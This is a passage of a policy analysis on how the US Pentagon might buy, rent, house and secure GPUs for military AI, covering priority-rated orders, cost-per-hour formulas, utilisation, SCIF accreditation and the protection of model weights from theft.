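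The Pentagon's bargaining position is far stronger when it buys weapons. In the document that contains its AI request, the Department of War describes long-term agreements with missile makers that lock in unit prices and give the companies enough certainty to expand production. An interceptor maker has few other customers and needs the government's permission to sell to most of them, so it has poor alternatives to a deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon can also usually demand certified cost data from a weapons maker before agreeing a price. The law exempts commercial products from that requirement, and Nvidia's GPUs would normally qualify as commercial.

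### Priority-rated orders

Unlike a company, a state can legally require suppliers to fill its orders first. The US government can do this for national defence orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Commerce Department writes the detailed rules and lets the Pentagon put priority ratings on its own contracts.

A contracting officer marks an order with a rating, either DO or DX, and a required delivery date. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders. A DX order also goes ahead of DO orders, and only programmes approved by the secretary or deputy secretary of defence may use that rating. The company must normally accept a rated order and reschedule other work if that is the only way to meet the date. It puts the same rating on its orders to suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The Act protects the company from liability to customers whose deliveries are delayed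 as a result.

The company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it does not have to charge less. In the bargaining example, a rating would rule out the $110 price, so the Pentagon would pay $100, the same as everyone else, and get earlier delivery.

AI Arsenal looks well suited to this treatment. If its GPUs amount to about two weeks of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia could supply them all first and delay its other customers by about two weeks, or by less if it spread the deliveries over a year. The main limit is that the rules bind companies in the United States, while Nvidia relies heavily on the chipmaker TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Washington could claim GPUs that Nvidia already had or was due to receive, but it could not order those factories to make more.

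Giving priority to rated orders makes other customers wait. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of its treatment for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer had to give priority to Covid-19 vaccines under rated orders. If rated orders were used for GPUs, the customers who had to wait could include the AI developers whose models the Pentagon wants to run.

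There is no well-known case of the government using a rating to take a large GPU order away from commercial customers. It has probably received some GPUs under DO ratings, since the Pentagon routinely puts these ratings on its contracts and many military systems contain GPUs. But the Department of War did not propose ratings in its case for AI compute. Its requests under the Defense Production Act are for money to expand production, which comes under a different part of the Act from ratings. It requested $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and other incentives, including in microelectronics, and another $6.4 billion for critical minerals.

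The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Commercial buyers such as Amazon would have had the same priority as the Pentagon. The Senate put the measure in its defence policy bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law.

### The intelligence agencies' $9 billion

A buyer with priority access to GPUs still needs somewhere to put them. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion for advanced chips for American spy agencies, in an article reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Congress still had to provide the money before the chips could be bought. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million from other uses to get some computing capacity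 sooner. The report relied on unnamed current and former officials, and a White House spokesman refused to discuss the matter and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

The $9 billion was for both chips and infrastructure that could support Grace Blackwell, an Nvidia product that needs a great deal of power and special liquid cooling. Because the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had not set aside enough money for suitable facilities in earlier years, they could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. They run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud. Even if the money had arrived at once, they would have had to wait a long time for Amazon and other providers to build data centres for the new chips.

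Nine billion dollars is less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over four quarters, so rated orders could probably have secured the chips. They would have done much less to get the missing buildings built. A priority rating is therefore worth most to AI Arsenal if construction is well advanced when the GPUs arrive. Otherwise, the government would be taking scarce GPUs from companies that could use them immediately and putting them in storage.

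The NSA got through the shortage partly because the White House chief of staff let it keep using an Anthropic model that runs best on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. A buyer that can do useful work on older or different chips does not have to accept whatever price and delivery date Nvidia offers.

### Contract terms and the Oracle licences

A company that won't lower its price may still concede other terms. A GPU buyer might ask for penalties for late delivery, the right to exchange an order for a newer generation, or a fixed price for later purchases. These terms can matter a lot to a government, because its purchases tend to take so long that the product has changed by the time the order arrives.

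Deals for AI models show how much a buyer's terms depend on which other suppliers it could use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with several of the biggest technology companies, which accepted "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic had refused that condition, and the contract it was finalising with the NSA left the phrase out and barred the use of its model on Americans' data. The Pentagon could choose among several suppliers, while the NSA wanted one model in particular. This probably doesn't fully explain the different terms, because officials also said that the spy agencies, which already face legal limits on surveillance of Americans, did not need the broader wording.

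The best recent example of pooled buying by the Pentagon is a software contract. In July 2026 it awarded Oracle $7 billion over ten years, combining its existing Oracle licences in a single agreement. The expected saving is $441 million (Collins, 2026, *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal*), a discount of 5.9 per cent if the Pentagon would otherwise have paid $7.44 billion. The saving is a forecast and will be hard to check, because nobody can observe what separate contracts would have cost.

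Software is also easier to get a discount on than GPUs. An extra copy costs Oracle almost nothing, and selling one to the Pentagon doesn't leave fewer for other customers, so Oracle's minimum price is close to zero. But replacing software the Pentagon already depends on would be slow and expensive, which weakens its bargaining position. On balance, I expect a discount on scarce GPUs to be smaller than Oracle's 5.9 per cent. Even at that rate, the Pentagon would save about $1.1 billion on $19.2 billion of equipment, and it would lose all of that saving by buying 6 per cent more GPUs than it needed.

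The Oracle deal is also evidence that buying power does not depend on ownership. The Pentagon got its saving by combining licences, and Oracle still owns the software.

### Ending duplicate purchases

The federal government buys AI in a scattered way. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found 1,743 federal contracts with AI in their descriptions between September 2023 and March 2026, of which the Defense Department held 1,319. Of the companies involved, 87 per cent had only one or two contracts. Agencies awarded a significant number of the contracts without competition.

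Many small contracts may be for different things rather than duplicates of one another. Almost all the spending that Denford and colleagues could classify was on professional services and information, so we can learn little about GPUs from their figures. Still, there seems to be little to gain from bringing in the civilian agencies, because the Defense Department's contracts could be worth up to $90.7 billion, out of $91.8 billion for the whole government. If GPU purchases follow the same pattern, a joint federal order would be about 1 per cent larger than one from the Pentagon alone. The main exception is likely to be the Department of Energy, whose supercomputer contracts may not mention AI.

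Audits of pooled buying for more ordinary goods and services have found modest savings. In *Strategic Sourcing* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, looked at four large departments that pooled about $25.8 billion of purchases in fiscal 2011. The departments reported saving $1.8 billion, or 7 per cent, close to the Oracle forecast. In *Federal Buying Power* (2020), the GAO credited a wider effort with saving $27.3 billion in three years. It also criticised the White House budget office for focusing on how agencies sign contracts and doing less to help them define what they need.

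That criticism is especially relevant to GPUs, because sharing them can reduce the number needed. Two commands might each use 1,000 GPUs at their busiest and 400 the rest of the time. If each buys its own, they need 2,000 in total. If they share and their busy periods never coincide, 1,400 are enough. That saves 30 per cent, which is much larger than any discount the Pentagon could plausibly negotiate with Nvidia.

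In a war, though, both commands would probably be busy at once and would need all 2,000 GPUs. The Pentagon would have to either buy enough for a war and leave some idle in peacetime, or buy fewer and make less urgent users give up theirs in a crisis. Secrecy rules could also stop one agency from using another's spare GPUs. The Pentagon could use hourly records from its existing clusters to see how often busy periods overlap, and so how many GPUs it could do without.

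## Owning compared with renting

Whether the Pentagon would save money by owning GPUs also depends on how much it uses them. An owner pays for a GPU around the clock, while a customer who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. At November 2026 rental prices, owning is cheaper than renting by the hour if the GPUs are in use more than about a quarter of the time. A commercial AI company could easily use its GPUs that much, but it is less certain that the armed forces would. If rental prices fall, GPUs would have to be in use more of the time for owning to be cheaper.

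### The cost of a useful GPU hour

The cost of each hour of useful work on a GPU that the state owns is:

c = [(P − S)/L + O] / (8,760 × u)

P is the installed cost of the GPU, including its share of the server, the network and the building. S is what the owner can recover after L years of service, so (P − S)/L is the yearly loss of value. O is the yearly running cost, mainly electricity, repairs and staff. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and u is utilisation, the share of those hours in which the GPU does useful work.

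Owning and renting cost the same when c equals the hourly rental price r. Solving for utilisation gives the break-even point:

u* = [(P − S)/L + O] / (8,760 × r)

Suppose a GPU costs $60,000 installed, lasts five years, is then worth nothing, and costs $6,000 a year to run. The owner spends $12,000 + $6,000 = $18,000 a year. At a rental price of $4 an hour, a full year's rent is $35,040, so the break-even utilisation is 18,000/35,040, or about 51 per cent.

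### Late-2026 prices

Those figures are round numbers, and GPUs now cost more. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published by the venture capital firm Wing, draws on purchase orders for Nvidia's GB300 system, a cabinet of 72 GPUs. Buyers placing small orders paid just under $5.0 million per cabinet. Getting each one running in an existing building brought the total to $5.68 million, or about $79,000 per GPU.

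A state that builds its own data centre has to add the cost of the building. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of everything except computer hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. A GB300 cabinet draws up to 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, so each GPU's share is about $27,000. That brings P to about $106,000. An estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), works out at $82,000 per GPU including infrastructure, but it is for the older and cheaper GB200.

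The building will outlast the GPUs. If it lasts 15 years, two-thirds of its value remains after five, so S is $18,000 even if the GPUs are then worthless. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,000 per GPU a year on Data Gravity's figures. Adding $2,000 for repairs and staff, which is a guess, brings the yearly running cost, O, to $4,000. The total yearly cost is then $17,600 + $4,000 = $21,600, or $2.47 for every hour of the year, whether the GPU is busy or idle. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a similar figure, $2.31, for the largest cloud companies, which buy more cheaply.

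Rental prices vary much more than this. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $9.32 an hour in November 2026 for the B300, a close relative of the GPU in the GB300. At that price, the break-even utilisation is 26 per cent. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the slightly older B200 at $12.87 an hour in Amazon's cloud for American government customers, 4 per cent more than in its ordinary American data centres. Compared with renting at that price, owning a GB300 breaks even at 19 per cent utilisation.

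Customers who commit in advance pay far less, with a median of $5.02 an hour for the B300. But they also pay for hours they don't use, so the break-even formula doesn't apply to them, and their rate can be compared directly with the owner's $2.47. The owner's advantage depends on how long the need lasts. A year's reserved rent is about $44,000 per GPU, and at that rate an owner recovers the cost of the hardware in just over two years. Owning therefore makes sense for a customer who is sure of needing the GPU for five years, but not for one who is sure of only one year.

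The next table shows the owner's cost per useful hour for different service lives and rates of use. The last column shows the break-even against the on-demand price.

| Service life | 30% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 80% utilisation | Break-even at $9.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.23 | $7.34 | $4.59 | 39% |
| 5 years | $8.22 | $4.93 | $3.08 | 26% |
| 7 years | $6.50 | $3.90 | $2.44 | 21% |

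A fall in utilisation from 80 to 50 per cent raises the cost per useful hour by 60 per cent, a bigger increase than if the GPUs lasted three years instead of five. The purchase price matters less than utilisation or GPU lifespan. The largest cloud companies pay about $4 million for a GB300 cabinet, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. If the Pentagon got the same $1 million discount, its cost per useful hour would fall by 13 per cent. It could save as much by raising utilisation from 50 to 57 per cent.

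### Costs outside the formula

The formula treats money as free. A buyer who pays $106,000 today either borrows it or gives up something else, and to include this, accountants replace the simple division by L with a capital recovery factor:

i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−L))

where i is the yearly interest rate. With no interest and a five-year life, the factor is 0.20. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers in its model of a commercial data centre, and 0.13 for buildings. Those factors raise the owner's cost from $21,600 to about $26,500 a year and the break-even from 26 to 32 per cent. A government that borrowed at 4 per cent would break even at about 30 per cent.

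The comparison also leaves out the cost of delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. That estimate is for a commercial site, which loses revenue, while a military site would lose the use of its machines. If the GPUs have already arrived, the delay also uses up part of their useful life. A GPU that spends one year of its five-year life in a warehouse costs 18 per cent more per year of use.

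Data Gravity's hardware figure excludes storage and the switches that join cabinets into one large cluster. Epoch's building figure is for commercial sites, so a hardened SCIF would cost more. Renting also has extra costs, since cloud companies usually charge separately for storage and for moving data out.

### Why military GPUs may sit idle

Commercial clouds keep their GPUs busy by renting them to customers who need them at different times, but a military's users all tend to need them at once in a crisis.

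Suppose a headquarters needs 200 GPUs for ten months of the year and 1,000 during a two-month crisis. Owning all 1,000 costs $21.6 million a year and, at their average utilisation of 33 per cent, is cheaper than renting every GPU by the hour. However, the headquarters should decide separately about the GPUs it needs all year and those it needs only in the crisis. The extra 800 are used for one-sixth of the year, below the break-even of 26 per cent. Owning 200 and renting 800 for two months costs $15.2 million at $9.32 per GPU-hour, or $19.4 million at Amazon's government price, and both totals are lower than the cost of owning all 1,000. The headquarters should own the extra 800 only if it expects crises to take up more than about three months a year.

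This works only if somebody has 800 GPUs to rent, and in early 2026 hardly anybody did. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described on-demand capacity of every type as sold out. The research firm had trouble finding even 64 of the older H100 GPUs, and customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s at Amazon. Amazon now lets government customers reserve capacity up to eight weeks ahead for as long as six months, in blocks of up to 64 servers (AWS, 2026). Each B200 server holds eight GPUs, so one block has at most 512. Reservations are useful for a planned exercise, but in a sudden war the Pentagon would rely on whatever was free that week, though a priority-rated order might move it up the queue. This part of Amazon's cloud also does not handle secret data.

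Owning spare GPUs is partly a form of insurance. Owning the extra 800 costs about $6.4 million a year more than renting them for two months at $9.32 per GPU-hour, and the government pays that difference to be sure of having them.

Secrecy makes idle time harder to avoid. Operators can't move a GPU from a top-secret network to unclassified work for an afternoon and then move it back, so each network needs its own spare capacity.

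The containers of GPUs that the Department of War wants for forces in the field would probably have the lowest utilisation of all. A container that works only while its unit is deployed, for three months a year, costs $9.86 per useful hour even if it is busy every hour of those months. The reason to buy one is that units in the field may be unable to reach a cloud. Smaller hardware would reduce the waste. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for Portuguese public services that runs on one machine with about 48 gigabytes of GPU memory, a sixth of what a single GB300 GPU has, partly because the model's weights are stored at lower precision. Answering questions about passports is much easier than planning a battle, but a unit with a narrow task may not need the most expensive GPUs.

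An owner can also use quiet hours for work that can wait, such as fine-tuning models or searching old satellite images, though those hours are worth less than urgent ones. Cloud companies sell interruptible time on the newest GPUs at a discount of about 46 per cent, according to Sarı, so an hour of this work is worth about $5 rather than $9.

### Measured utilisation and the federal record

Published measurements of GPU utilisation are scarce, and they measure different things. Microsoft researchers reported in 2019 that GPUs assigned to jobs on one of the company's shared training clusters were computing only about 52 per cent of the time. Meta kept a single large job, the training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, running for more than 90 per cent of the time despite hundreds of interruptions. The 71 per cent figure in Epoch AI's cost model is an assumption about electrical load, so it doesn't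 measure useful work.

The Pentagon does not appear to publish a comparable figure for its GPU clusters. National supercomputing centres often keep their machines well occupied by making researchers queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and jobs arriving at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the length of a job, where u is utilisation. The average wait is therefore one job length at 50 per cent utilisation and nine at 90 per cent. Waits are shorter on a large cluster but still grow with utilisation, and an air defence crew cannot wait for results the way a researcher can.

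The government's record with ordinary data centres is discouraging. The number of federal data centres grew from 432 in 1998 to more than 1,100 in 2009, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that agencies used some servers at as little as 5 per cent of capacity. At that rate of use, a GB300 would cost about $49 per useful hour. The White House budget office started closing surplus centres in 2010 and later set a target of 65 per cent for server utilisation. Agencies closed thousands of centres and saved billions of dollars, but the auditors found that most agencies missed the utilisation target. In 2021 the auditors were still criticising the budget office's guidance on how to measure utilisation.

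These audits covered conventional servers, many of which ran one program for one office. Modern software can share a GPU cluster among many users, and GPUs are expensive enough that managers should notice idle ones. Still, the government took years to find out how little it was using the machines it owned. A new GPU programme could avoid that delay by recording utilisation from its first day.

### How long GPUs stay useful

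A GPU can keep working after it is no longer worth running. Cloud companies typically spread the cost of AI servers over four to six years, according to Data Gravity, and until late 2025 financial analysts often criticised six years as too long. The GPU shortage has since lent support to the longer estimate. SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rates they had agreed two or three years before, and the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

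Over a longer period, rents have fallen. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average H100 price of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. That is a fall of about 30 per cent a year, though nearly all of the decline came before August 2025. If the B300's on-demand price fell at that rate from $9.32, it would average $5.17 over five years, and the break-even utilisation would rise from 26 to 48 per cent. An owner who has already paid for the hardware can't benefit from cheaper rents.

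There are already some signs of oversupply. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that prices for the B200 and H100 rose in the week to 28 November while the B300's fell, so it is too early to plan on a glut.

Old GPUs rent for more than some performance tests would suggest. Customers pay about 40 per cent as much to rent an H100 as a B300. Yet on one set of tests, the best GB300 system produced about 17 times as much output per GPU as the best H100 system, according to SemiAnalysis. At that ratio, a new GB300 could do the work of one H100 for about $1,300 a year, including a share of the purchase price. An H100 may well cost more than that in electricity and upkeep alone, so on this measure its owner should scrap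 it. But the newer GPU's advantage is smaller on other work, including some training, and many customers can't get the newer GPUs.

Software improves too, and owners can benefit without buying anything. SemiAnalysis found that better software alone raised the output of a B300 as much as 14-fold. A military owner would need engineers who could install such improvements quickly on isolated networks, or its GPUs would fall behind identical ones in a commercial cloud.

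Falling costs are therefore a reason to buy in stages. If the same work will need far fewer GPUs in two years, a state that buys its whole fleet now will pay more than it would have paid later, but waiting would leave it without that capacity in the meantime. The state could instead own enough for its steady present needs, rent the rest, and decide each year how much to add.

Government-owned GPUs need a regular replacement budget. At $106,000 per GPU, the $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal would pay for about 278,000 GPUs, or fewer in hardened buildings. Replacing their hardware every five years would cost $4.4 billion a year at current prices, over ten times the $420 million projected for the whole major equipment line in 2031. Newer hardware also costs more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* prices a cabinet of Nvidia's next-generation hardware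 at about $9.1 million. Each of those cabinets may draw around 250 kilowatts, so a hall built for GB300 cabinets could power little more than half as many of the new ones.

A company can set aside part of its revenue each year to replace its machines, but the Pentagon usually has to ask Congress for new procurement money. One alternative is a working capital fund, which charges military users for services and uses the fees to cover costs, including replacement. DISA already provides some of its computing this way. Charging commands for GPU hours would also discourage them from reserving GPUs they don't use, although a commander shouldn't have to worry about the bill in an emergency.

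### Rented equipment on government premises

A government can also pay a company to install equipment in a government building and provide it as a service. DISA is trying something close to this with Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). In November 2025 HPE (2025) announced a ten-year, $931 million agreement to modernise DISA's data centres with GreenLake, its system for running a private cloud on a customer's own site. TechInformed reported that the agreement followed a prototype that began in 2024, with trials in Pennsylvania and Utah, and that deliveries were due to start in 2026.

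The equipment can be managed on site with no connection to outside networks. Lee and Wang, in *HPE wins US$931M Pentagon cloud contract to modernize defense data centers*, describe it as a place for highly classified work that cannot move to the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's contract for commercial cloud services. DISA describes it more cautiously. In DefenseScoop's *DISA awards nearly $1B deal to Hewlett Packard Enterprise*, an official says the project will "complement, not interfere with" the commercial contract and serve specific uses. The prototype also merged several DISA systems into one, which should make machines easier to share.

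HPE usually owns the GreenLake equipment and charges customers for metered use, often with a minimum payment. Its announcement of the DISA deal does not specify who owns the hardware or how DISA will pay, so the terms may differ. Ownership and payment terms determine who bears the cost of idle machines. Suppose a customer pays $5.02 per GPU hour but must pay for at least 60 per cent of all hours. If it uses only 30 per cent, each hour used costs $10.04, compared with $8.22 for an owner. At 60 per cent or more, it pays $5.02 per hour used, while an owner would pay $4.11 or less.

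HPE can't rent a GPU inside a sealed military network to another customer when DISA isn't using it. HPE would have to recover the cost of idle hours from DISA, so this arrangement lacks the main saving of a public cloud. The arrangement can still relieve the government of some work and risk. The contract could require HPE to replace ageing hardware on a schedule, and DISA could pay each year from operating funds instead of paying the full price upfront.

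The agreement is also small, averaging $93 million a year. If DISA spent all of that on GPUs at the reserved price of $5.02 an hour each, it could rent about 2,100 year-round, but much of the money will go on ordinary computing and software. DISA could use the contract to learn how well metered payment works on a classified site before it commits billions to its own GPUs.

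## Security requirements for classified AI data centres

A government official must inspect and accredit a data centre before it can hold the most closely held intelligence, whether the state or a company owns the building. The Pentagon wants its AI Arsenal sites to be both "hardened" and SCIF-accredited. The government publishes detailed rules for accreditation, which protects secrets from spies, but the Pentagon's request does not define hardening, which protects a building from attack. Accreditation alone may leave a site open to attack, because a SCIF can have plasterboard walls, which would not stop a drone.

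Companies can meet the same accreditation rules as government operators, so government ownership adds less to security than its supporters suggest. The number of sites and the people with access to them probably matter more.

### From choosing a site to accreditation

The basic rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies. Builders work from a longer document, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

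An accrediting official and a site security manager first consider who might attack the site, how, and with what consequences. They must find out who occupies the neighbouring buildings, and they may add protection if a hostile country has an embassy nearby. A military base has an advantage because its fences and guards count as "security in depth", meaning extra layers that an intruder must cross first. If a SCIF keeps secret material outside safes, guards must normally respond to an alarm within five minutes, but with security in depth they may take 15. This rule would probably apply to an AI data centre, because its operators can't keep thousands of running servers in safes.

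The site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the accrediting official must approve before the government awards a building contract. The plan covers identity checks, searches of workers and vehicles, and protection of the blueprints.

Workers who build classified data centres in the United States generally do not need security clearances. American companies should do the work with American citizens, though they may also use permanent residents. The rules are stricter abroad, where the Pentagon wants some of its regional compute centres. Americans with security clearances must do the finishing work there, such as closing up the walls. They need secret clearances in countries where the espionage threat is low or medium, and top-secret clearances in other foreign countries. Specially trained Americans watch uncleared workers in case they hide listening devices.

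The standard SCIF wall has three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation between the studs. Sites that need more protection against break-ins add steel mesh or plywood. A SCIF has one main door. If no guard is there to recognise people, the entry system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system must admit no more than one in 10,000 unauthorised people.

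The building also has to keep electronic signals from leaking out. Computers give off faint radio waves, and a spy with a good receiver may be able to work out what they are processing. The government uses the name TEMPEST for both the problem and the protection against it. A certified specialist reviews the building plans and decides whether the site needs radio shielding, such as foil inside the walls. A large site may need less shielding because signals weaken before they reach land that outsiders can enter. The Navy decided in July 2023 to require shielding in all its new SCIFs, according to Adamo Security, a company in the SCIF business.

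Finally, the accrediting official or a deputy inspects the finished building. After accreditation, the site's security officer inspects it every year, and the government must inspect it at least every five years. If the official finds conditions unsatisfactory, the SCIF can lose its accreditation, and its secret material must then move to another SCIF. An office with a few safes can manage this, but a large GPU cluster could not move, so a security fault might put a whole data centre out of use.

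An intelligence agency must accept another agency's accreditation of a site if the site needed no waivers. This should make it easier for agencies to share GPUs, although a guest agency still needs a formal agreement and a separate review to use the host's computers.

### Changing rules, cost and delay

In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence gave all existing SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet Directive 705 (Fisher, 2026, *Modernizing the Secure Area*). Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, called that year's changes the largest in 15 years and expected many older SCIFs to need rebuilding, with shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors. But in May 2026 the government stopped requiring compliance plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. The 2021 specifications still apply, but a revision is coming, and accredited sites will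 not be exempt from it.

A data centre designed now may have to meet stricter shielding rules soon after it opens. Installing the shielding during construction would be prudent, because adding it later could mean shutting down the GPUs.

Published evidence on the cost and delay of building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) comes mainly from people in the SCIF business and covers offices more than data centres. Fisher, a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, says a SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation take 12 to 24 months or longer. Stolley and colleagues, who are lawyers, say accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months.

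Much of a data centre's cost is electrical and cooling equipment, so it would be a mistake to multiply the whole cost by three or four. The earlier estimate of $106,000 per GPU included $27,000 for the building and its equipment. If walls, floors and roof make up a fifth of that $27,000, and SCIF standards triple their cost, each GPU would cost about $10,800 more, and AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would buy about 253,000 GPUs instead of 278,000. Both the fifth and the tripling are guesses, and protection against bombs or drones would add further cost.

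If GPUs sit in storage until the building is accredited, the delay could be the bigger expense, so the Pentagon would do better to order them later.

### Pipes, repairs and cleared staff

A large data centre is harder to seal than an office because liquid has to carry most of the GPUs' heat out of the building. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants as few openings in the walls as possible, because metal pipes can carry signals out. The TEMPEST specialist may ask for grounding or a non-conductive section of pipe. Engineers can also keep the liquid that cools the chips in a closed loop inside the SCIF and pass its heat to a second loop that crosses the wall. Many commercial data centres already do this, so it need not cost much extra.

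Power lines should enter a SCIF at a single point, but commercial operators like to bring in two separate supplies so that one accident cannot cut off both. The accrediting official has some discretion and may have to weigh the risk of spying against the risk of losing power.

A large AI data centre needs repairs every day. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 such faults a day, or 9,000 a year. A restart fixes some of them, but if half need a repair, technicians would have to replace parts about 12 times a day.

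A manufacturer's technician without a clearance needs a cleared escort at all times, and an escort who does not understand the work cannot tell a repair from sabotage. When staff discard equipment, the SCIF rules require them to erase its temporary memory and to remove and destroy any permanent storage. A GPU board has small permanent memory chips that hold its basic software, so the owner may be unable to return a failed board under warranty. The Pentagon should therefore negotiate the right to keep failed parts and still get replacements.

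Installing the first GPUs should be easier than replacing them. Technicians can put them in before the site holds any secrets, but they would have to install the next generation in a working SCIF, among machines processing classified data.

All of this work requires cleared people, who take a long time to find. In late 2024 the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. The Pentagon also plans to build its sites at the same time, so they would all compete for the same technicians, escorts and TEMPEST specialists. A contractor would have to recruit from the same pool.

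### Impact levels and isolated networks

SCIF rules cover the building. A company that offers the Pentagon cloud services must also get approval for its computer systems at one of four "impact levels", which Akamai summarises:

| Level | Data the cloud may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release |
| 4 | Unclassified information that needs protection |
| 5 | The same, plus unclassified national security systems |
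| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

The baseline for Impact Level 6 has 618 security controls, according to Schellman, a firm that audits cloud security. A Level 6 cloud needs dedicated hardware in a facility approved for classified work, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* argues that such a service no longer counts as "commercial".

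Top-secret clouds are outside this scale and need separate approval. SCIFs are necessary only for sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra limits on access. By planning a whole portfolio of SCIFs, the Pentagon would pay for more protection than unclassified work or most secret work requires. In return, it could move any work to any site without rebuilding the walls, although each data hall would still need approval for the networks it used.

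The military has separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The classified networks have no direct connection to the public internet, but encrypted lines join distant sites, so a commander overseas can use a model running in the United States.

New models and software updates have to cross a controlled gap to reach these networks. The developer packages the files with a digital signature, which lets the recipient detect any change. Staff on the unclassified side scan the package for malicious code. They then carry it across on an approved drive or send it through a data diode, a device that physically restricts data to one direction. On the classified side, other staff check the signature, test the model and install it.

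Transferring a model to an isolated network is quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Testing and approval take far longer. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT even for unclassified work only after months of security testing. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a "fast-tracked" move of classified work to other companies' models, about five months after the Pentagon announced agreements with new suppliers. Since developers now release new models every few weeks, military users could be several versions behind. Slow approval also delays security fixes, so an isolated network may run software with publicly known flaws.

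### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels according to the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
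| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states, in routine operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time without help from national security agencies. Its recommendations included isolated networks, strict physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that releases a model's answers but never its weights.

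Developers have since adopted parts of this. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection at about SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, and at SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. Anthropic did not design these controls to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, so they fell well short of SL5. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and in that year's defence policy law Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys.

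A SCIF on an isolated network has some of the protections of SL4 and SL5. Remote attackers have no direct route in, guards can search bags for drives, and shielding makes it harder to pick up stray signals. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that following its telecommunications guidance may not satisfy the separate information security requirements. A SCIF can still contain badly configured servers or chips with hidden flaws.

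It also offers limited protection against people allowed inside, who could carry out a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized drive. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a top-secret clearance, took classified documents out of a secure facility in Massachusetts and shared them online until his arrest in 2023.

Limits on outgoing data would help prevent data theft, but less so at a busy site. A model that produces 1,000 words or word fragments a second sends out roughly four kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need about eight years to smuggle out a terabyte. A large site that produced a million words or fragments a second would send out the same amount in three days, so its operators would have to set limits for each user or server rather than one for the whole building.

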